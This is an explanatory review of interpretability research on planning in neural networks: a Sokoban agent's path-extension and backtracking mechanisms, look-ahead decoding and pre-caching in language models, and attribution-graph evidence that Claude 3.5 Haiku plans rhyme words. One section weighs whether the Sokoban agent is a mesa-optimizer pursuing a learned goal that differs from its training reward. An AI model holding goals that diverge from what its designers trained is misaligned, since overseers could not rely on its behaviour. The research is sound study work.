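Extension alone would continue paths through walls and past targets. The encoder and channels that mark fixed objects prevent this by adding negative values at those squares. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the extension kernels and these negative values as parts of a learned transition model, which represents where each move leads and which moves are impossible. Since the agent is model-free, it must have learned these rules from reward alone.

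The path lasts from one move to the next mainly because the kernels keep rewriting it. When the researchers replaced the LSTM's long-term memory, c, with its average value at the start of every step, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state h, which the kernels read, the agent solved no levels.

### Erasing a path that fails

The kernels that spread positive values also spread negative ones. If square 3 of the corridor were a wall, the channel would be negative there, and the kernels would spread the negative value to squares 2 and 4. The fragments would then shrink back towards the box and the target. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

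The researchers watched the network build a plan in a 20×20 level with one dead end. A path growing from the target reached a junction where it could go straight on or turn. The straight kernel is stronger, so the path went straight, met a wall, turned a corner and ran into a second wall. The negative value there spread back along the path and weakened it as far as the junction. This let the other branch grow until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network stopped backtracking and produced a plan that went through the wall.

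The researchers also tested this on 512 levels, looking for moments when a path's activity on a square fell by more than half in one step just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, including the competition between directions, but they did not test this explanation by filtering those cases out.

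### Choosing between two equal paths

A box may have several workable routes. Among the short-term channels, the kernels connecting different directions are negative, so a strong value for "down" on a square lowers the value for "right" on the same square. Each channel also reinforces itself, so over a few ticks the strongest direction remains and the others fade. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. It doesn't act on the long-term channels, so a move planned for now doesn't suppress one planned for later.

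Their clearest example has one box, one target, and two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. At the second tick of the first step, both routes are visible in the channels, and the values for "down" and "right" are close on the box's square. The extension kernels lengthen both routes. Four ticks later, "down" dominates on the box's square, and the rest of the right-then-down route disappears. A slight bias toward "down" in the network's weights breaks the tie. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

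The winner-takes-all mechanism appears early in training. At about 10 million steps, directions still tended to reinforce one another, but by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training, the weights had the full pattern. Most of the benefit from thinking steps had appeared by about 70 million steps. This order is consistent with the agent needing a way to settle on a route before extra thinking steps help.

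In a second experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues tested how the network chooses between paths, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the hidden state so that both routes were already under construction, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, because that route arrived with the higher activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route. The network therefore usually takes the shorter route only because it takes fewer ticks to complete, not because it compares lengths.

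### Other training runs and larger boards

All of this comes from one trained network. To check whether the mechanism also appears in other training runs, Taufeeque and colleagues searched four more DRC agents for path channels automatically, without training new probes. They labeled a channel if it predicted a particular kind of future move almost perfectly (an area under the curve above 0.95). On the original network, this method agreed with the hand labels for the box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each of the other four, compared with 38 in the original. All four had both short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels. The main text reports the winner-takes-all pattern in all of the networks, but the detailed results show it in most of them. This part of the evidence comes from averaged weights. The paper reports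 the pruning and memory tests only for the original network.

Larger boards are a more demanding test, because they show whether researchers can use the account to predict a failure and repair it. The agent trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls, and its last part accepts no other size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part, which has about 800,000 weights, with a 135-parameter probe that predicts the next move. The probe agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves on medium levels. With the probe, the agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions. It also solved levels with long zig-zag lanes up to 15×15, but failed at 16×16 no matter how long it had to think.

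The failure comes from the path channels, where activity fades as a path gets longer. On a 40×40 level, it died out after 10 to 15 squares. During training, the weights only had to be strong enough for small boards. When the 2025 team multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in its appendix the agent succeeds at 1.2, while at 1.4 the 40×40 plan gets stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board changes at random. The fix is strong evidence for the account of how the agent extends paths, since multiplying all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. But the fix is fragile, and paths fade again on much larger boards.

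### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's procedure as a parallel search from both ends. They watched the probe's arrows change in handmade levels and found several kinds of revision:

- The agent first planned to push a box down a corridor that it would thereby have blocked, and a few ticks later the plan showed a longer route around it.
- Two boxes had routes to the same target, and one of them then switched to a different target.
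- The researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of the level, and a new route formed. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels and not in others.
- On boards that contained no agent at all, routes from boxes to targets still formed, although in some levels they later vanished.

Bush and colleagues take the first two as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. These are selected examples, five of each kind, with no count of how often revision fails. In one counterexample, a level from the 2024 study, the agent repeatedly tries to put two boxes on the same target, the same conflict it resolved in the examples above.

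In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search, for two reasons. First, they couldn't find a value attached to each plan. A probe reading the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the agent's estimate of future reward. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, but no pattern in them matched the value of particular routes. The whole-board probe was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on, which predicts future reward because every step reduces it.

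The second reason was a comparison with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores partial solutions in order of their estimated total length. If the agent searched this way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* examines many positions, but it did not. This is weak evidence against search in general, because a network that extends all its paths at once needs more ticks for longer paths but not for more alternatives. Extra thinking did help most on levels with long solutions, as expected from a parallel process.

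The 2025 findings weaken the case against search. In the two-path example, the network represents both routes at the same time, which the 2024 study had not found, and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the agent's method as bidirectional search and compare its parts with those of a conventional search algorithm, including the transition model and a value for choosing between plans.

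It is still disputed whether the strength of a path is an evaluation of its outcome. Strength partly reflects the outcome, since a path weakens when it hits a wall and strengthens when it reaches a target. But it doesn't take length into account, is greater in some directions for no good reason, and depends on which path connects first. This is enough to meet Bush and colleagues' definition, which requires only that an agent avoid or improve a bad plan, but not the 2024 definition, which requires selecting the plan with the highest value, if "value" means an estimate of how well each plan would turn out.

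The mechanism also works locally, choosing between directions on a single square. The paper describes nothing that compares two complete solutions to a level with four boxes. It acknowledges that it can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which the agent sometimes does to save walking. It also reports that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can alter the plan for reasons unrelated to which plan is best. Sokoban is difficult largely because one box can block another, and the reverse engineering explains this part of the agent's play least.

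### The mesa-optimizer claim

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Such systems matter for AI safety because their goals could differ from the ones their designers trained them for. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have settled whether any agents are mesa-optimizers. They present the Sokoban agent as an example, citing its planning process and the strengths of its path channels, which they call its learned value function.

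They add that this value function differs from the training reward, a difference they describe as benign. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so shorter solutions earn more reward, but the path channels don't record length. The evidence is the experiment in which the 13-square route beat the 7-square one.

The evidence for the planning is stronger than the evidence for the goal. The agent clearly builds routes that end at targets, drops those that hit obstacles and acts on the result. Calling the path strengths a value function is an interpretation, and the paper says they only resemble one. A standard value function estimates future reward. The network has a separate output that does this, and it probably reflects route length by counting active squares. So the per-step penalty doesn't affect how the agent chooses between routes, though the separate output apparently accounts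 for it.

The experiment on route length is also artificial, because the researchers wrote two half-finished routes into the agent's hidden state on a single level. In normal play the agent usually finishes planning the shorter route first, and its choices look much like those that would maximize reward.

The agent tries to get boxes onto targets, which is what training rewarded, and the experiment doesn't reveal a rival goal either. Routes still formed on boards without an agent, where no reward is possible, but they aren't clear evidence of a goal. The encoder and extension kernels would produce those routes whenever a box and a target are in view, whether or not anything in the network represents the aim of connecting them.

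## Can a language model's later words be read early?

Researchers can read some of a language model's later words from a single hidden state. On ordinary text, they can do this only a few tokens ahead, and much of the information they find seems to be there because it also helps the model predict the next token. Other probes predict properties of a whole reply, such as its length or the animal in a story. These probes were compared with weak baselines, and when Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models act on such information, the results were mostly negative.

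### Reading past the next token

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious that its hidden states hold information about later tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In their running example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", and they wanted to know whether it also holds "York" and "City".

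The table compares four ways of getting later tokens out of one hidden state. The last column shows how often each method found the token after next from layer 14. The figures are rounded.

| Method | How it works | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map to tokens | trained weights turn the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary | 25% |
| Linear map to a later state | trained weights predict the last-layer state at a later position, and the model's own output layer converts it into a token | 25% |
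| Fixed prompt | the state replaces the one at the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and the model carries on from there | 20% |
| Learned prompt | the same, but with a ten-token prompt that training has tuned to bring the information out | just under 50% |

For comparison, a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20.1% of the time. The linear maps, the method most similar to the Sokoban probes, beat it by only about five percentage points.

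The learned prompt did much better, but its result depends partly on information outside the hidden state. Pal and colleagues give the model the true tokens in between, so it already has "New" in its input when it has to predict "York". The method also uses all the later layers of GPT-J, which contain much knowledge of which words go together. It therefore measures how much the hidden state helps a capable model continue the text, which is a looser test than linearly decoding the later word from that state.

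Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names that span several tokens, the learned prompt was right 44% of the time two tokens ahead, 42% three tokens ahead and 37% four tokens ahead, where the tests stopped. On text in general the scores were similar or slightly higher. (In Ma and Rui's later study, probes on ordinary prose had nothing left to add by eight tokens.)

Two further details suggest that easy cases contribute a lot to the score. Pal and colleagues used only examples where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The score also rose sharply with the model's confidence about the next token. The learned prompt found the token after next in 26% of cases when that confidence was below 30%, and in 95% when it was above 90%. When a model has just started a stock phrase, it is confident about the next word, and the word after that is almost determined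 too.

Later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Pal and colleagues built a display of the decoded continuation at every layer. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" first decodes to place names such as Australia and Boston, then to *Back to the Future* in the late layers.

Moving a hidden state into a different prompt is an intervention, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that state in the original prompt. The transplanted state is the new prompt's only source of information about Madison Square Garden, whereas in the original prompt the model can attend to those words again when it writes "York". The copy of the answer at "in" might therefore make no difference there.

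### Why would the information be there?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one token because it will be useful at a later one, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and this happens to help later as well.

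The difference comes from how training works. Take a text of three tokens, A, B and C. At A, the model forms a hidden state h1 and predicts B, and a loss L1 measures how badly it did. At B, it forms a second state, partly by reading h1 through attention, and predicts C, with loss L2. Training adjusts the model to reduce L1 + L2. Since L2 depends on h1, the correction to h1 has two parts:

ordinary gradient at h1 = ∂L1/∂h1 + ∂L2/∂h1

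The second part is the loss at the second token reaching back to the first. Wu and colleagues remove it in what they call *myopic training*. The model can still read h1 when it predicts C, but training no longer adjusts h1 to make that prediction easier:

myopic gradient at h1 = ∂L1/∂h1

Suppose that strengthening some piece of information in h1 by one unit would raise L1 by 0.1 and lower L2 by 0.3. Ordinary training strengthens it because the total loss falls by 0.2. The model then trades a little accuracy on B for a better prediction of C, which is pre-caching. Myopic training takes only the effect on L1 into account, so it weakens the information. If strengthening it would lower both losses, both kinds of training strengthen it, and the help with C is a breadcrumb.

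A myopic model can therefore leave breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues call the difference in loss between the myopic model and the ordinary one the *myopia gap*, and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps. A small gap means that a model could do about as well without pre-caching. A particular model might still pre-cache, so they devised a second measure and applied it to GPT-2.

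### A task that forces pre-caching

To check that transformers (the type of network behind these language models) can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without it. At each of 64 positions the network receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin flip. If the flip comes up 0, the correct output is x itself. If it comes up 1, the correct output is

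sin(10·x₁) + sin(10·x₂) + … + sin(10·x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer. But a two-layer network does best if it computes that sine straight away in its first layer, so that later positions only have to collect ten finished values and add them up in the second. Otherwise it has to work out all ten sines at once in a single layer.

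The table gives the error for networks trained each way, where a network that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Chance that a position needs the sum | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks hardly improved on always answering zero. The ordinary networks learned to pre-cache even in the first row, where about 90% of the stored sines are never used. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the state after the first layer. Wu and colleagues chose the factor of 10 because it leaves almost no linear relationship between x and its sine, so the probes could not have computed the sine themselves.

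Multiplication gave a similar result. A GPT-2-sized network with ordinary training multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, and a myopic one did so 26% of the time. Wu and colleagues also padded the inputs with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict. The ordinary network got better with padding, apparently because it used the spare positions for calculation. The myopic network got worse, and its accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

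These networks prepare for the future without holding a plan under any of the three definitions given earlier. They compute a sine from a number they have already received and store it for use in later outputs, but the sine doesn't represent any of those outputs. Planning can also occur without pre-caching, since a representation of a later word might also be the most useful information for predicting the next one.

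### How much pre-caching happens in ordinary text?

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28. The myopic model, whose training never shaped earlier hidden states for later use, reached 3.40, a myopia gap of 0.12. A version that could not read earlier hidden states at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text.

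The myopic model was better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to use and it can put all its capacity into the next token. It fell behind as the passage went on, as we would expect if the ordinary model does a little pre-caching.

The second measure is how much the ordinary model sacrifices on the current token to help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues trained another network to predict only the next token, giving it the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. The ordinary model was therefore sacrificing almost nothing, and Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

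They then repeated the comparison on the Pythia family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards, the gap widened as the models grew. They took this as a sign that larger models prepare for later tokens in a way that small ones can't. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed more data than they used, so this time they continued training each published model both ways. The larger gap may therefore be partly due to performance lost in retraining a network that already relied on pre-caching.

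Another result makes it harder to treat pre-caching as a matter of size alone, because models far smaller than GPT-2 did much worse without it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap about six times as wide as GPT-2's. The texts and the amount of training differ, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. The models may also have learned more slowly with myopic training, and the run lasted only 1,000 steps.

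Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles did about equally well on the myopic and ordinary models. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into the original story a token is, at least in the two middle layers.

Rofin and colleagues also point out a third way for seemingly useless information to get into a hidden state, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful at B, training will build it into those weights and the model will run it at A as well, whether or not the result is used there.

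They measured the three routes in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained the network once and fitted probes for the contents of each square. Then they repeated the identical training run and measured at every step how much each part of the gradient pushed the network towards the representation that the probes had found. For squares that did not affect the next legal move, the influence of the next-token loss was indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching had a small positive influence and circuit sharing a larger one. So a probe can find information that is irrelevant to the next move, and pre-caching may not be the main reason the network represents it.

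### Do look-ahead readings rely on pre-cached features?

If pre-caching makes later tokens readable, the readings should draw mainly on pre-cached information. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Training a model this size again would cost too much, so they needed a measure that works on the trained model.

They began with features, directions in the hidden state that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder finds them by learning to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions out of a large set, in this case about 16,000 for layer 15. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues took texts in which it was strongly active, set it to zero at the token where it was strongest, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at the next token and at the ones after that. Their measure is the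 ratio

Q = (total change at later tokens) / (change at the next token)

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the following three by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, then Q is 1. A feature with a low Q mainly affects the next prediction. A feature with a high Q has most of its effect later, and Rofin and colleagues treat it as pre-cached. A feature for the article "An" has a Q of 0.011. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code has a Q of more than 13,000, which is possible only if removing it barely affects the next token. Features for code and text structure were over-represented at both extremes.

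Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps, much like those of Pal and colleagues, to predict a token up to five places ahead from the hidden state. They measured how closely each feature's direction lined up with the directions that a map used most, and compared this with the feature's Q. The correlation was negative for every look-ahead distance, meaning that the maps relied less on features with delayed effects than on features that help with the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that look-ahead in language models arises because neighbouring predictions need similar information, not because of implicit planning.

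The result fits the small myopia gap in GPT-2 and the strong link between confidence and accuracy in *Future Lens*. It is good evidence about what linear look-ahead readings detect on ordinary text, but the conclusion about planning goes beyond what the experiment shows.

The most important limitation is that Q can be low for a feature that takes part in a plan, because the feature may also influence the tokens before its target. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a feature for "accountant" that is active at "is" would push the model towards "an" at once and towards "accountant" one token later. Its large immediate effect would keep its Q modest, so it would count as a direct feature rather than a "pre-cached" one. Yet Hanna and Ameisen call this kind of influence on the words before a target backward planning.

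Each map also predicts only the token at a fixed distance. A feature for a class definition may change much of the code that follows without determining which token comes exactly four places later, in which case it would do little to improve a linear map's prediction. The rhyme word at the end of a line poses the same problem, because its distance varies with the length of the line.

A correlation across more than 14,000 features describes the typical feature. If a model plans only rarely, such as when it writes verse, the few features involved would hardly affect the correlation, and maps trained on a broad sample of text would gain little from using them. Rofin and colleagues derive Q as an approximation to the balance of influences near the end of training, so it describes the finished model and can't show why a feature first developed. All of these measurements come from one layer of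 one small model.

### Predicting properties of a whole reply

A model could plan the shape of a reply even if the individual words are unpredictable. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict six properties of a reply from the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a chat version and a base version (the model before it learns to follow instructions).

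| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | answer a general request | number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | solve a maths problem step by step | number of steps | – |
| Story character | continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | which of four animals | 25% |
| Multiple-choice answer | explain briefly, then choose | which of five options | 20% |
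| Answer confidence | answer a difficult exam question | whether the answer would be right | 50% |
| Factual consistency | discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | whether the verdict would match the truth | 50% |

The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, which makes them more flexible than the linear probes used on the Sokoban agent. Dong and colleagues tried different sizes and found that performance levelled off at around 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property. The probes beat chance on all four classification tasks. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on a different dataset for the same task, for example when trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another.

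Beating chance is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompt alone predicts a good deal about the reply. A request to explain why oceans matter will get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a long maths problem tends to need more steps. A classifier that sees only the text of the prompt could learn such patterns, and would be the counterpart of the raw-board baseline in Sokoban. In the multiple-choice task, the probe may have found the answer, which the model could have computed while reading the question, rather than a decision about how the reply would end.

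Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets with hidden states taken from replies a few tokens before the revealing word. Guessing the animal at that point is much easier than guessing it from the prompt. If the test sets included such cases, the scores overstate how much the model had settled before it began to write.

Three further findings bear on how to interpret the probes:

- In each of four model families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models had more readable replies. The pattern didn't hold across families, so a larger model from one family could score below a smaller one from another.
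- When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that models plan more than they can report. It would also happen if the probes had learned which kinds of question get long answers, and the models made no use of that information.
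- For the animal and for answer confidence, they also applied the probes at points throughout the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model outlines the reply, then concentrates on individual words, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. The dip is hard to interpret, because a model could keep a plan at an early token and attend to it when needed, and a probe on the middle tokens would miss it.

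In 2024 work, Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the same kind of information at the scale of paragraphs. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of this work, tokens where the context shifts may encode information about the next paragraph.

Hanna and Ameisen object that none of this decoding requires planning. Dong and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable token, so the prompt determines the reply. Every property of the reply can then in principle be computed from the prompt, so a probe can succeed even if the model has no plan, as it would on the model that counts in twos.

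When Dong and colleagues patched in hidden states from another prompt on the animal task, the animal seldom changed, which fits this objection. The model could presumably still attend to the original story when choosing an animal, and may have made the choice then. Dong and colleagues leave the causal question open and call it the main challenge for later work.

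## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku pick its rhyme before writing the line?

Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhyme before writing the line in at least some couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for possible rhyme words active at the newline position, before the model had written any of the second line. When they changed those features, the model ended the line on a different word and wrote a different line leading up to it. The studies of story animals and reply lengths lacked causal evidence of this kind. It is less clear how often the model plans a rhyme when nobody intervenes, or whether it weighs one rhyme against another.

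Rhyme is a good test of planning because it restricts the last word of a line before the line begins, while leaving the earlier words mostly free. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers expected the first and had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

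### How the researchers trace a computation

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a *replacement model*, a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku with more readable parts. Besides attention, the original has multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers trained another network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to do the work of the MLPs with 30 million features, only a small fraction of which are active at any one time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features represent steps in the computation. The researchers label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active.

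The copy is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but their size shows how much of the computation the features miss. The researchers also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from each earlier one, from the original model and hold them fixed. The input to any feature t is then a simple sum:

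input to t = Σ (a_s × w_s→t) + contribution of the error nodes

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w_s→t is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Their product measures the influence of s on t. In an invented example, a feature that makes the model write "rabbit" receives 2 from a feature at the newline position, 0.5 from a feature for hunger and 0.5 from error nodes, so two-thirds of its input comes from the newline feature.

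An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these influences. The researchers start from one word the model wrote and trace the influences on it back through the layers and tokens. They delete the features and connections that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what a token received from an earlier one but not why it attended to that token.

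The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph linked "Dallas" to "Austin" through features for Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

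Two details affect how much such a test proves. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which removes the concept and also pushes the model away from it. Their method also holds the earlier layers at fixed values during the intervention, so the graph and the model's internal activity are guaranteed to agree to some extent. They therefore treat changes in the words the model writes as the most important evidence.

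### Where "rabbit" comes from

The researchers gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step. The researchers then traced what caused it to write "rabbit".

If the model had improvised, features for rhyme and features for meaning should have come together at the end of the line. Instead, an important part of the circuit was at the newline position:

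1. On "it", the last word of the first line, features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et" become active.
2. These activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline position.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features promote other features that make the model write "rabbit".

This account is simplified. Other features in the graph favour sounds from earlier in the word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One late-layer feature discourages the token "rabbit" while favouring the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

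The newline has a similar role outside verse. The same team often found features for harmful requests on the line breaks after a user's message, so the model seems to store conclusions about the text so far on such tokens.

The graph doesn't show how the model identifies words that rhyme. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), a study of the open model Llama 3.2, argues that Lindsey and colleagues did not rigorously examine the sound representations the circuit depends on. The carrot couplet can't settle this, because "grab it" and "rabbit" are similar in both spelling and sound.

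### Changing the planned word

The table lists the interventions on planned words.

| What the researchers changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed planned words or rhyme sounds at the newline, or injected different ones | Probability of the last word | The last word depended strongly on the planned words and rhyme sounds |
| Suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", at one token at a time | Probability of the last word | An effect at the newline and at no other token |
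| Suppressed "rabbit" | The word in the place of "like" | A transition that suits "habit" |
| Repeated the changes in the first row and let the model write the whole line, 500 times per experiment | Wording of the line and its last word | Differently built lines that lead to the new word |
| Injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems | Last word | The injected word in 70% of cases |

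The model passes the second of the four tests, because changing the early representation changes the later word in the predicted way. In the Sokoban levels with two routes, even random vectors often sent the agent down the other route. That is less of a concern here, because a language model has thousands of possible last words and a random disturbance would hardly ever make it write "green".

A more serious worry is that the "green" feature might make the model write "green" wherever the feature is switched on. The researchers found it in a different poem, and it responds to the word in many contexts, including misspellings. But if that were so, steering on a token near the end of the line should have been at least as effective as steering at the newline. Steering near the end of the line had no effect, so the model evidently reads the planned word from the newline.

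The planned-word features are also active only on the newline token. Storing a plan at one early token could explain why Dong and colleagues saw accuracy dip in the middle of replies.

Anthropic points out that the line ending in "green" makes sense but no longer rhymes. After "green" was injected at the newline, the rest of the computation did not restore the rhyme, at least at the injection strength the researchers used. The rhyme therefore seems to affect the line mainly through the choice of the planned word.

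If the 70% figure comes from testing two words in each of 25 poems, it represents 35 of 50 cases. It may count near-synonyms as successes, because one line that Lindsey and colleagues present as a success ends in "timid hare" after they injected "rabbit". More importantly, the experiment shows that the model will usually write towards a word that researchers place at the newline, but it doesn't show how often the model puts a word there itself.

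### Does the plan shape the words in between?

The first two experiments in the table can't answer this question, the third of the four tests, because they measure only the last word. They show that the planned word influences the end of the line, as the early representation of Austin does in Hanna and Ameisen's example.

To look for an effect on the earlier words, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph, tracing back from "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline. These promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a", and the comparison features promoted "like". A simile is an easy way to connect a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition suited to "habit".

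The researchers then changed the features at the newline and let the model rewrite the entire line. The structure of the sentence changed along with its ending. The sample lines from the 25 poems show a similar pattern. Three of the four published lines with "green" injected end in "and green", as in "vibrant and green". Three of the four with "rabbit" injected contain "like a", the construction the graph had linked to "rabbit". These lines are selected successes, but the two words clearly lead to different kinds of sentence.

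To pass the test, the new wording must also make the new ending more likely than the old wording did. This is plausible for most of the examples, since "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and" leads to "green" far more naturally than "His hunger was like a starving" does. It is less plausible for a line about a chatbot that tried to be "helpful and green". Lindsey and colleagues estimated the probability of each ending while the intervention was active, so their estimates combine the intervention's direct effect on the final word with any effect of the new wording. It would be cleaner to switch off the intervention once the model had written the middle of the line, then compare how likely the new ending was after the old and new versions.

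The worked example is still good evidence of backward planning, because the graph predicted a specific effect on a specific word and the intervention confirmed it. There is much less evidence that the model routinely writes its lines this way.

### Do two candidates amount to weighing alternatives?

Lindsey and colleagues claim that the model knows its ending in advance and also that it is "considering multiple alternatives", which they count as one sign of planning. Their evidence is that "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at the newline, and that the model ends the line with "habit" when they suppress "rabbit".

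The strong form of the fourth test, search, also requires the model to evaluate its candidates. The model wrote "rabbit", so something must have favored that word. But the described circuit includes no comparison of the two words, such as a check on which would give the better line, and no competition between them like the winner-takes-all mechanism in the Sokoban agent.

We would also expect two active candidates in a model that only predicts. Any language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens at once, and the most probable one is selected without any evaluation of where each would lead. The model may treat rhyme words at the newline in the same way, activating several that fit the sound and topic, each to a different degree. If the carrot in the context already favours "rabbit", no further choice is needed.

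The fallback to "habit" doesn't pass the weak form of the test either, because the researchers removed the first candidate rather than the model rejecting it. A better test would use a first line whose most obvious rhyme is a word that no sensible second line could end on, and check whether that word is active at first and then replaced by another. This would correspond to the Sokoban levels in which the agent first plans a push that would block a corridor and then drops it.

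### How often does this happen?

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words or that the model may not always plan. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder captures only part of what the model represents, so the true rate among these poems could be well above half. The rate for poems in general could also be below half, because they don't present their poems as a representative sample.

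This only partly answers the first test, which is whether the later word can be read better than a suitable baseline can predict it. Lindsey and colleagues didn't train a probe and measure its accuracy on new poems. Many rhyme words are also easy to guess from the first line alone. Someone who reads about a person grabbing a carrot might well think of a rabbit, so a baseline given only the text could sometimes predict the word too. This is less of a problem because the intervention results show that the model uses the information at the newline, whether or not a reader could have guessed the word.

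The researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose the published examples from those successes and call them "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. Even in these cases, they believe they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic adds that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. Choosing examples from the successes matters for any comparison with the Sokoban agent, because researchers scored that agent's probes on whole test sets.

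### Planned words in newer Claude models

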